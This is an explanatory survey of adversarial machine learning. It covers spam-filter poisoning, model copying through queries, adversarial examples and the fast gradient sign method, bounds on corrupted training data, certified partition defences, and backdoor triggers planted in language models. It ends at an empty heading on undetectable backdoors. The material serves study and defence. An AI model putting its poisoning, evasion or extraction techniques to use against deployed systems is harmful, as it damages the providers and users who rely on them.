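# Poisoned data, stolen models and adversarial inputs: how machine learning's default security assumptions fail

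## What is assumed about training data and models, and how three attacks break it

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Mail filters, face recognition, fraud detection and the large language models behind chatbots all work this way. Adversarial machine learning studies attempts to make these systems fail or to steal them. The field developed in the 2000s around spam filters and network intrusion detectors, and has since become very large. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference document from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024 on a single preprint server.

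Three attacks recur in this literature. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wishes. An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately alters at the time of use to cause the model to make a mistake (the NIST document calls this evasion). Model extraction means learning about a model, or copying it, by sending it queries and studying the answers. In weight theft, a cruder related attack, an intruder or insider takes the files that hold the model's parameters. All of these attacks work against systems that perform well on the usual tests, because those tests rely on assumptions that the attacks break.

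### Training, testing and use

Suppose a mail provider runs a spam filter and retrains it every week on its users' mail. Software turns each message into a list of features, $x$, such as which words occur in it. Each message has a label, $y$, either "spam" or "legitimate", which comes from what users click. The filter is a function $h_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ are the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

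*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, as one of its two main case studies. The filter's parameters amount to a score for each word, which rises the more the word has appeared in spam and falls the more it has appeared in legitimate mail. The filter combines the scores of a message's words and compares the result with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

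What the provider wants is a filter that makes few mistakes on mail in general. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write this as a small expected loss:

$$r(h) = E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell_h(x,y)\,]$$

Here $D$ is the probability distribution that messages and their labels come from, and $\ell_h$ measures how wrong the filter's answer is. Nobody knows $D$. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples the provider happens to have:

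$$\hat r(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_h(x_i,y_i)$$

A low $\hat r$ on the training messages is little evidence that the filter will work on new ones. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) mentions the extreme case of a lookup table, which returns the right label for every training message and is useless for any other. So the provider holds back some messages, trains the filter on the rest, and scores it on the ones held back. If the score is good, the provider puts the filter into use and keeps $\theta$ fixed until next week's retraining.

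The held-out score is a good estimate of a model's error on $D$ if the test examples played no part in choosing the model. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if a builder picks $k$ models without reference to the $n$ test examples, the measured error of every one of them lies within roughly $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ of its true error on $D$. With 100 candidate filters and 10,000 test messages, that is about two percentage points. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains why the distribution matters. A model learns correlations but cannot tell which ones reflect causes. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, every correlation that held in training also holds in the test, and the model gets credit for it. If later inputs come from a different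 distribution, those correlations may vanish, and the score no longer estimates the model's error on the inputs it receives.

### The two assumptions

The representativeness assumption is that training examples and later inputs come independently from the same distribution. Write $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the training examples and $z_{n+1},\dots,z_{n+m}$ for everything that arrives afterwards, each $z$ being a message with its label. The assumption is then

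$$P(z_1,\dots,z_{n+m}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n+m} D(z_i)$$

The examples are identically distributed because the same $D$ appears in every factor, and independent because their joint probability is simply the product of those factors. Textbooks abbreviate this as "i.i.d." For mail, it means that next week's messages come from the same distribution as last week's, and that nobody wrote one message based on what had happened to another.

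A held-out score cannot show whether this assumption holds, because the test messages come from the same collection as the training messages. It can only show that the two parts of that collection agree. Papernot and colleagues consider the more important part of the assumption to be that the distribution in deployment is also $D$. Sculley and colleagues think the assumption often fails in ordinary deployments, with only modest harm, but that it cannot be rescued as a basis for evaluating generative AI. A chatbot's possible inputs are all strings up to some length, and its earlier answers feed into its later ones, so it is hard to say what a test for "same distribution" would consist of.

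The secure-model assumption is that outsiders can neither read a model's parameters, structure or training process (secrecy) nor change them (integrity). Either part can fail without the other. Statistical theory includes neither, so the quantity $r(h)$ is the same whether one company holds $\theta$ or everybody does. Perhaps for that reason, researchers tend to leave the assumption unstated or leave it for others to address. Papernot and colleagues, for instance, set aside the confidentiality of data and model during training as a traditional access-control problem.

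### What a spammer can do to the filter

The spammer can plant training messages by sending mail stuffed with ordinary words. Users correctly mark it as spam, and the next retraining raises the spam score of every word in it. The filter then starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. If this happens often enough, users switch the filter off, and the spammer's advertisements get through. The attack does not require users to mark spam as legitimate, which Huang and colleagues point out is hard. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used this attack to make SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. On a webmail service, the spammer can also open accounts and mislabel mail directly.

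Planting breaks the representativeness assumption during training, because part of the sample now comes from a distribution the spammer chose. It also breaks integrity, because when a system retrains on outside data, the spammer can change $\theta$ by supplying some of that data, without touching the provider's computers.

Spammers' older trick is to reword their messages. Nelson's (2010) doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives the example of "V1@gra" for "Viagra", which a person reads easily but a word-counting filter treats as a new word. Spammers also pad their messages with text from unrelated sources. Both tricks garble the advertisement, which then sells less, so the spammer looks for the smallest change that gets past the filter. The training data are sound and both halves of the secure-model assumption hold, but the messages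 that arrive no longer come from $D$.

Finally, the spammer can copy the filter. The spammer opens an account with the provider, sends it many test messages, and records which ones reach the inbox. A second filter trained on those results becomes a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that the spammer can examine freely. The idea dates back to at least 2004, when John Graham-Cumming, in a talk described by Huang and colleagues, used one statistical spam filter to find words that another would let through. The number of queries needed depends on what the spammer already knows. Barreno and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the filter draws might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes.

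Copying the filter breaks only secrecy. The training data remain representative, users' mail still comes from $D$, and the filter is as accurate as before, so a provider who monitors only accuracy won't notice. The same is true when an intruder downloads the parameter files. The provider loses property, and the thief can test rewordings on the copy in private and send only one that gets through. The test messages used to copy the filter are themselves mail, so copying can become a form of poisoning if the weekly retraining includes them. An intruder who instead edits $\theta$ or the training code breaks integrity while the data stay clean.

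Weekly retraining lets the filter catch up with new spam and makes last month's copy of it outdated. But Barreno and colleagues noted early on that a system that keeps changing gives an attacker the chance to shape the change. Last week's model often helps to select or clean this week's training data, so an attacker who plants a small enough amount of poisoned data to pass in the first week shifts the model slightly and can plant somewhat more in the second. Huang and colleagues worked this out for a detector of unusual network traffic and called it the Boiling Frog attack.

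### Drift and deliberate choice

Data distributions change even without attackers, for example when slang shifts, a shop starts a newsletter, or people write differently in December. Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, an introduction from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, notes that researchers have long understood this and have developed methods to handle it, under names such as "concept drift". An adversary poses a different problem from drift, even fast drift.

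Because drift does not look for the filter's mistakes. Suppose the filter is wrong about one spam message in a thousand. Ordinary drift may push that to two or three in a thousand, and the average loss $r(h)$ describes the situation perfectly well. A spammer who can find the one message, and send that one, does not care about the other 999. What matters then is a maximum. For a message $x$ with true label $y$, and a set $S(x)$ of rewordings that would still sell the product, the relevant quantity is

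$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell_h(x', y)$$

and a small average of $\ell_h$ over $D$ puts no useful limit on it. Papernot and colleagues take the point to its extreme. The guarantees of learning theory concern expected loss only, so a model could score 100% and still be wrong on every input to which $D$ gives zero probability. Those are just the inputs that an attacker is free to write.

The same holds for training data, as a small experiment by Kegelmeyer shows. An ensemble of decision trees (many simple classifiers that vote) learned to predict pass or fail in product inspection from 500 training examples. When an attacker flipped labels at random, nearly 200 of the 500 had to be wrong before accuracy on clean test data fell noticeably. The defender could detect this attack early, because accuracy measured on held-back parts of the training data dropped from the start. A second attacker with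 the same power over the data grouped similar examples into clusters and flipped every label in one cluster before moving to the next. With 100 labels flipped this way, accuracy on clean test data fell to about 60%, while the defender's check on held-back data still showed around 90%. This is probably because the held-back examples from a tampered cluster had the same wrong label as the ones used for training, so the check counted the model's wrong predictions as correct. The experiment covered only one dataset and one kind of model.

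### How researchers have stated the broken assumption

Huang and colleagues framed the problem in terms of stationarity, the assumption that training data and later data have the same distribution. They wrote that violations of it "comprise the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms" and that withstanding them is the central problem. An attacker needs only some control over either the training data or the later data to violate it. They also noted that a separate assumption, that data points are independent of one another, can fail when an attacker coordinates many of them or, as in their network study, chooses the size of each disturbance based on the traffic already there. Their remedy was to use algorithms that assume less about their data, which are harder to fool but usually need more data to learn the same thing.

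Almost all learning algorithms assume that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, according to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018). This is reasonable for machine translation or the game of Go, but it leaves a gap in the design of the models themselves. A standard neural-network classifier divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on and cannot answer "none of these". Papernot gives the example of an insurer's model with three categories: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. If the model receives the records of someone who is only short-sighted, it will still pick one of the three. It would do so even if training had recovered the underlying distribution perfectly, because nothing checks whether an input belongs to that distribution, so on this account more data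 of the same kind would not help.

In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) distinguished attacks that violate the "identical" part of the i.i.d. assumption from those that violate the "independent" part. He argued that most work on adversarial examples concerns the first kind, in which attackers replace the natural distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ with another, $p_{\text{adv}}$, usually by changing natural inputs slightly. Few researchers had studied the second kind, in which attackers need not alter any inputs. An attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then keep resubmitting it.

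The arithmetic is short. If the model's ordinary error rate is $r$, the attacker needs $1/r$ tries on average to find a mistake. Out of $m$ inputs, the rest are then all errors, which gives an error rate under attack of

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If an image classifier has a 2% error rate, an attacker needs about 50 tries to find an input it gets wrong. Repeating that input for the rest of a 10,000-input run produces about 9,950 mistakes, an error rate of 99.5%. To hold the attacked rate to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate, $r$, of about one in 10,000, which Goodfellow thought out of reach for many tasks. The usual defences against altered inputs don't stop this attack, because they leave $r$ above zero. A model that changes as it runs does help. Goodfellow's toy version remembers every input and refuses to answer a repeat. A spam filter could refuse by treating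 the message as spam, but an honest message sent to two users would also count as a repeat.

Bulk mail is almost a pure case of this attack, and it clearly shows the weakness of a good average score. Secrecy also matters, because an attacker who holds a copy of the model can search offline for 10,000 different mistakes and present each of them once. Goodfellow conceded that this defeats his memory defence completely.

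All three statements are about distributions, so they account for poisoning and adversarial examples but not model theft. They therefore don't give a single root cause for the insecurity of machine learning. Papernot discusses theft separately, under the old security principle that a design should stay safe even when outsiders know it.

### What a threat model contains

Whether these attacks matter to a provider depends on who is likely to attack it. A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, capability (what the attacker can change) and budget.

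The spammer's goal might be to get one advertisement through, to make the filter unusable, or to obtain a copy of it. Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers. Definitions vary, and Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data and use "gray-box" for everything in between. They regard white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case, and black-box attacks as the most practical.

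Under capability, the same document lists control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use and the source code, the ability to send queries, and any limit on the attacker's control over labels. The form of control also matters. Huang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can insert a few examples and write them freely, as a spammer can, from one who can change every example slightly, as someone who adds traffic to a network can. The number of inserted examples is a meaningful measure of the first attacker's strength but not of the second's.

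Researchers most often leave out the attacker's budget. Papernot remarked that early work counted the attacker's costs and that most later work did not, probably because so much of it used images, which cost nothing to alter. But cost can determine whether a defense works. Making a website's anti-bot puzzle hard for machines does little good if attackers can pay people almost nothing to solve it. Goodfellow contrasts a guarded door, where every failed attempt to fool the face recognition system risks arrest, with a detector of faked images that anybody can probe from anonymous accounts. The same error rate may be tolerable at the door but far too high for the online detector to be useful.

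Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, is that security should not rest on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. Papernot gives two reasons why it applies to models. First, an insider may leak a secret model, or somebody may extract it from a device that runs it. Second, an attacker without the model can build a surrogate from queries, and inputs that fool the surrogate often fool the original as well. Nelson accepts the principle but warns against judging systems by how they fare against an all-powerful attacker, because every system fails that test and the result reveals little about real threats. These positions are largely compatible, since an email provider loses little by assuming that spammers know its learning algorithm, and can do so without also assuming that they write a third of its users' mail.

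The vocabulary for attacks still reflects an older scheme from Barreno and colleagues, which sorts them along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory ones, which do not. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate ones. Security violation separates integrity attacks, in which hostile inputs pass as harmless, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. "Integrity" here refers to the classifier's decisions, so a reworded advertisement that gets past a spam filter violates it even though nobody has altered the model.

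| The spammer's act | Influence | Specificity | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting mail full of ordinary words, so that the filter blocks everything | Causative | Indiscriminate | Availability |
| Planting mail with the words of one expected message, such as an order to a competitor | Causative | Targeted | Availability |
| Rewording an advertisement until it passes | Exploratory | Targeted | Integrity |
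| Copying the filter through queries | Exploratory | Does not apply | Privacy, in a later and wider sense |

The last row fits the 2006 scheme badly because the scheme treated probing as a means to evasion and had no category for taking the model itself. Huang and colleagues added "privacy" in 2011, but they meant the privacy of the system's users. Vassilev and colleagues now classify model extraction under privacy too, though they acknowledge that traditional security would call it confidentiality. Backdoors also fit the scheme badly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. The usual attacker must therefore both plant training data and control a later input, which makes the attack both causative and exploratory.

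## What can be proved about corrupted data, hostile inputs and hidden backdoors

Theorists studied corrupted training data about twenty years before the first papers on fooling spam filters. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, considered a learning algorithm whose examples each have a fixed probability of being wrong, and assumed that an adversary writes the wrong ones. This adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of inputs and the current state of the algorithm. Valiant suspected that learning would work only if such errors were very rare, and Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a version of this. Like most proofs in this field, theirs covers the worst case. How useful such a proof is to a mail provider depends on how closely its assumptions match the provider's actual attacker.

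### When corruption puts an accuracy target out of reach

Let $\eta$ be the share of training examples that the adversary writes, and $\varepsilon$ the error rate that the provider wants to stay below. Kearns and Li showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if

$$\eta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Neither more data nor more computing power helps. Guaranteeing an error rate here means achieving it with high probability, whichever candidate rule is true and however the inputs are distributed. For a target error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.76%.

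The adversary wins by making two different truths produce the same data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simplified proof, which can be illustrated with mail. Suppose 95% of honest mail is a newsletter that everybody agrees is legitimate, and the other 5% is a payment reminder that is either legitimate or a scam. The provider has to learn which. Out of 10,000 training examples, the adversary writes about 476, all of them reminders with the wrong label. The other 9,524 are honest, and 5% of those, again about 476, are reminders with the right label.

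| Training examples out of 10,000 | If the reminder is legitimate | If the reminder is a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, labelled legitimate | 9,048 | 9,048 |
| Reminder, labelled legitimate | 476 (honest) | 476 (planted) |
| Reminder, labelled spam | 476 (planted) | 476 (honest) |

The provider sees only the totals, which are the same in both columns. A filter has to treat the reminder one way or the other, so in one of the two cases it gets 5% of all mail wrong. Collecting a million examples would not help, because the proportions would be the same. An adversary who controls more than 4.76% of the data can get the same result by leaving the excess uncorrupted.

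This depends on the adversary's freedom to write the message as well as the label. If errors merely flip labels at random, learning survives far more of them. Write $R(h)$ for the true error rate of a filter $h$. When each label flips with probability $\eta$, the filter disagrees with the training labels at a rate of

$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,R(h)$$

With 40% of labels flipped ($\eta = 0.4$), a perfect filter disagrees with 40% of them and a filter with 5% error disagrees with 41%. The better filter still disagrees with fewer labels, so the provider only needs enough data to detect a difference of one percentage point. In the standard bound, which Diochnos derives, the number of examples grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is 25 here. Diochnos also shows that the task gets no harder if labels are selected at random and an adversary decides whether to flip each one. This result does not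 extend to an attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt, as Kegelmeyer's experiment with clustered label flips showed.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. The best error that a fixed rule can guarantee is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ against the first adversary, which is Kearns and Li's limit solved for the error, and $2\eta$ against the second. At a corrupted share $\eta$ of 4.76%, these errors are 5% and 9.5%. The second adversary is stronger because it can destroy honest evidence. If the reminder makes up $2\eta$ of the mail, relabelling half of the reminders is enough to make the two truths look alike. A spammer who can only send in new mail is closer to the first adversary, while someone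 who edits web pages that a crawler will later collect is closer to the second.

A filter can do better by labeling each reminder at random. It is then wrong on half of them, or 2.5% of all mail, whichever label is correct. This example contradicts Kearns and Li's claim that their results also held for rules that flip coins. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) constructs a learner whose error approaches $\tfrac12\cdot\eta/(1-\eta)$ with a reasonable amount of data, and no learner can do better. It also shows that a fixed rule can do about as well when no single input is common. This is usually true of photographs, so the original limit is probably too pessimistic by a factor of two for many applications.

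Even under the original limit, an attacker who poisons little of the data can force only a small error rate. Poisoning one training example in 10,000 can force an error rate of about 0.01%, which no provider would notice. But this rate is an average over honest mail, so it barely reflects a backdoor, whose errors are concentrated on messages containing a trigger that honest people almost never send.

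### How average quality falls as the poison rate rises

Poisoning degrades a model gradually between the point where it has no effect and the point where the model misses its target. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved that, under smooth conditions, as the poison rate $\eta$ (their $\varepsilon$) grows from zero, the model's loss on clean data rises only in proportion to $\eta^2$.

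In their set-up, training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_\eta(\theta) = (1-\eta)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \eta\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

The theorem has three main conditions:

- Both losses are analytic near the clean optimum $\theta_0$, meaning that a power series describes them there, and the kind of poison does not change with $\eta$.
- The clean training loss has zero slope at $\theta_0$ and curves upward in every direction.
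- The loss used for evaluation is analytic too, and also has zero slope and upward curvature at $\theta_0$.

Let $g$ be the slope of the poison loss at $\theta_0$, and $H$ the matrix of curvatures of the clean training loss. Poison pulls on the parameters with strength $\eta g$, and the curvature resists, so the optimum moves to roughly $\theta_0 - \eta H^{-1}g$. The shift is proportional to $\eta$. But $\theta_0$ lies at the bottom of a bowl, where a small step of length $s$ raises the loss only by something proportional to $s^2$. With $G$ for the curvatures of the evaluation loss, the increase is

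$$\Delta \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\; g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

A model with one parameter shows the same thing. If the clean loss is $\theta^2/2$, the poison loss is $(\theta-1)^2/2$, and a fraction $\eta$ of the data is poisoned, the combined loss is lowest at $\theta=\eta$. The clean loss there is $\eta^2/2$, or 0.00005 at a poison rate of 1%. Under this law, removing nine tenths of the poison would remove 99% of the damage.

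Language models did not follow it. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with inserted chat-style documents, whose answers were either random bytes or French translations of English text. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text (the exponential of the average loss per token) with that of a clean model of the same size and training schedule. The relative increase in perplexity was close to a power law, $C\eta^a$, but $a$ was not a whole number, and it drifted with model size and during training. A power series contains only whole-number powers, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Stopping training before the optimum, as everybody does with language models, leaves a slope at the stopping point, which explains a term proportional to $\eta$ but not a fractional power.

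Their explanation relies on heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the signal. Suppose the model learns from some statistic whose size exceeds $u$ with probability of about $u^{-q}$. Taking the largest values at face value would give poisoned examples enormous leverage, so the learner clips everything above a threshold $\tau$. Clipping throws away clean signal and causes an error of order $\tau^{-\beta}$, where $\beta = q-1$. The poison causes an error of order $\eta\tau^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how much more a poisoned example can pull when the threshold rises. A higher threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. They balance at $\tau \approx \eta^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and because the loss depends on the square of the error,

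$$\Delta \propto \eta^{\,2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

With $q=3$ and $\gamma=1$ the exponent is 4/3, so removing nine tenths of the poison removes about 95% of the damage. As the tail gets thinner, $\beta$ grows and the exponent returns to 2.

The exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression model exactly and found two exponents. With ample data, each parameter receives many clean examples that dilute the poison, and the exponent is $2-2/q$. If the number of examples per parameter stays fixed while the poison rate shrinks, few parameters receive any poison, but a single poisoned example can dominate the parameter it affects. The exponent is then $q/(q+2)$. For $q=3$ that is 0.6, so removing nine tenths of the poison removes only three quarters of the damage.

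This account is still a hypothesis for real language models. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time has the same effect as clipping, because training settles the strongly curved directions first and leaves the flat ones almost untouched. In a 168-million-parameter model, they found numerical signs of the heavy tail this requires. They also had to assume that their training runs ended near the point where the two errors balance, and developers cannot set that point directly.

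These exponents describe only the model's average quality, which can stay high even when a targeted backdoor works. The poisoned documents did contain a trigger, a rare character repeated ten times, but Halder and colleagues drew their scaling curves from clean text alone. If one honest document in a million contains a trigger and the model fails completely on it, the average failure rate rises by one in a million, which clean perplexity would not reveal. The exponents also don't show how many documents a backdoor takes. Experimenters have planted one in language models with as few as 250 documents.

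### Counting poisons with separately trained models

A provider can also ask for a guarantee about one particular input, in terms of the number of poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into $k$ partitions and train a separate classifier on each. A hash function, which computes a number from an example's content alone, decides which partition the example goes in, so planting one example cannot move any of the others. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the data and fix the random seeds. All $k$ classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

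Each planted example reaches one partition and can corrupt at most one classifier. In the worst case, that classifier switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the outcome is certain to survive

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. (If ties go to the runner-up, one vote comes off the gap first.)

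Suppose 50 classifiers classify a picture of a truck, and 31 vote "truck", 12 vote "car" and 7 vote for other classes. The gap between the top two classes is 19 votes, so the certificate covers nine insertions or deletions of training examples. If each of the nine switched a vote from "truck" to "car", "truck" would still win 22 to 21, but a tenth could make it lose 21 to 22. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion and can affect two partitions, so the certificate covers only four alterations.

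The provider can compute this certificate from a training set that already contains up to nine planted images, because the clean training set is within nine changes of it. The certificate also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool classifiers trained without poison. If it does, the certificate is still valid, but the prediction it certifies is wrong.

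The method reduces accuracy because each classifier learns from only $1/k$ of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10, 50,000) and German traffic signs (GTSRB, about 39,000). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images provably keep the correct label.

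| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Trading accuracy for protection is reasonable for digits, which are easy enough to learn from 20 examples per classifier. The trade is poor on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network trained on all the photographs gets well over 90% right. The provider gives up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy for protection against nine planted images, or 0.018% of the training set. Adding partitions makes the results on CIFAR-10 worse, because the classifiers become so weak that the winning margin shrinks. With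 1,000 partitions, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images, so there is no median certificate.

The guarantee is much easier to achieve if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every classifier can then learn general visual features from the whole unlabelled collection and use only the labels in its own partition. With this version, Levine and Feizi kept 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels. A company that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them could use this defence, but not one that collects both images and labels from the web.

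Much better defenses against the stronger attacker may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an input right, no method can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$. Partitioning reaches that figure up to a constant factor if the base learner is as data-efficient as possible, because $N$ examples fill $N/n$ partitions that are each large enough. The conjecture also suggests that progress could come from learners that need fewer examples.

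Later work has improved the constant factors, which still matter in practice. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several classifiers according to a fixed plan and obtains larger certificates. Levine and Feizi pessimistically assume that one bad label gives the attacker control of an entire classifier. For label flips, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand, which is possible for sufficiently wide networks. With robust classifiers, a few partitions then gave stronger guarantees than many.

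Generated text is harder to certify because a language model picks each token (a word or part of one) based on the tokens before it, so a certificate for the tenth token no longer holds if the attacker can change the third. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) address this in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* by certifying sequences. They also distinguish a guarantee that no token changes from a guarantee that a particular harmful output cannot appear. Users often need the second, since it hardly matters whether safe cleaning instructions begin with "You" or "To". For agents that call software tools, they certified outputs against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the dataset. Their work covers data used after pre-training, such as fine-tuning examples. The method is slow because every model in the ensemble has to run to produce each answer.

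### How many tiny changes add up

Voting among partitions protects a model against corrupted training data, but it does not protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered at the time of use. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) gives the best-known theoretical argument about them, which is only a few lines long.

Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and decides by the sign of the total:

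$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

Let the attacker change every feature by at most $\varepsilon$. (From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the size of this change, as in most of the literature on adversarial examples.) To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each feature with a positive weight and adds $\varepsilon$ to each feature with a negative one. Every feature then contributes $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the score falls by

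$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

No single change needs to be noticeable, because the effects add up across all the input's features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. Suppose each weight has an absolute value of 0.01, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The score can then fall by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Under the usual logistic formula, a score of 3 means the classifier is 95% confident. The attack could lower that score to −2.9, and the confidence to 5%, without visibly changing the image.

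Random noise of the same size, with each pixel value going up or down by 1/255, typically moves the score by only about 0.015 because most of the contributions cancel. The attacker's change moves it $\sqrt{n}$ times as far, about 388 times in this example. A provider who tests a classifier on grainy photographs therefore learns very little about how it responds to deliberate changes.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many are close enough, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Instead of the weight, the attacker uses the slope of the loss with respect to each input feature, and moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This became a standard attack, called the fast gradient sign method.

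Its success supports the linear argument but does not prove that linearity is the whole cause. In that argument, vulnerability depends on the sum of absolute weights compared with the score an honest input usually gets. A large number of features is not enough by itself, because the scores of honest images may grow with it too. Halder and colleagues list several rival explanations, including the geometry of the decision boundary, properties of high-dimensional spaces, and features that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. Some of these are compatible with the linear argument.

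The provider can train a linear classifier to account for the worst-case attack. If the two classes are labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, then $y\,s(x)$ is positive when the answer is right, and the attack reduces it by exactly $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$. So the provider can minimise the loss on $y\,s(x)-\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$, which favours classifiers that don't spread small weights over thousands of unhelpful features. Adversarial training, which uses altered inputs as training data, does something similar for networks.

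### Why robustness can take more data

A provider who trains for the worst case may still not have enough examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense can need far more data once an attacker can alter the inputs, even if every other default assumption holds.

Their main example has two classes and $d$ features. Inputs from one class scatter around a centre $\theta$, and those from the other around $-\theta$. A typical entry of $\theta$ has size 1, and the random noise on each feature is much larger, with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but there are so many that a single labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with less than 1% error. If an attacker can change every feature by $\varepsilon$, a classifier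 built by averaging the examples needs a number of them proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ to keep the error low. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, ignoring constants, the error under attack stays close to one half for every possible learning algorithm.

The linear argument explains why the extra examples are needed. Suppose there are 10,000 features, the entries of $\theta$ are +1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and a single training example from the first class is used directly as the weights. A new input from that class scores 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so fewer than one in 10,000 scores below zero and is misclassified. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 40,700, or roughly 10,200.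 This exceeds the average score, so the classifier is now wrong more than half the time.

The errors in the weights largely cancel on honest inputs, but the attacker makes them all add up in the same direction. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in each weight and reduces the sum of absolute weights to about 21,500, so the same attack removes 5,400 points and succeeds less than once in a thousand tries. Going from one example to four is a small increase, but the ratio grows with the number of features. With 100 million features and noise scaled up by the same rule, one example is still enough for honest inputs, while resisting the attacker takes about 125.

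This gap is not universal. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose features take only two values, as in a black-and-white image. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values again needs only one example, because the rounding erases the attacker's small changes. So the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the data and on what the designer knows about them. Photographs have no obvious equivalent of this rounding.

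### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

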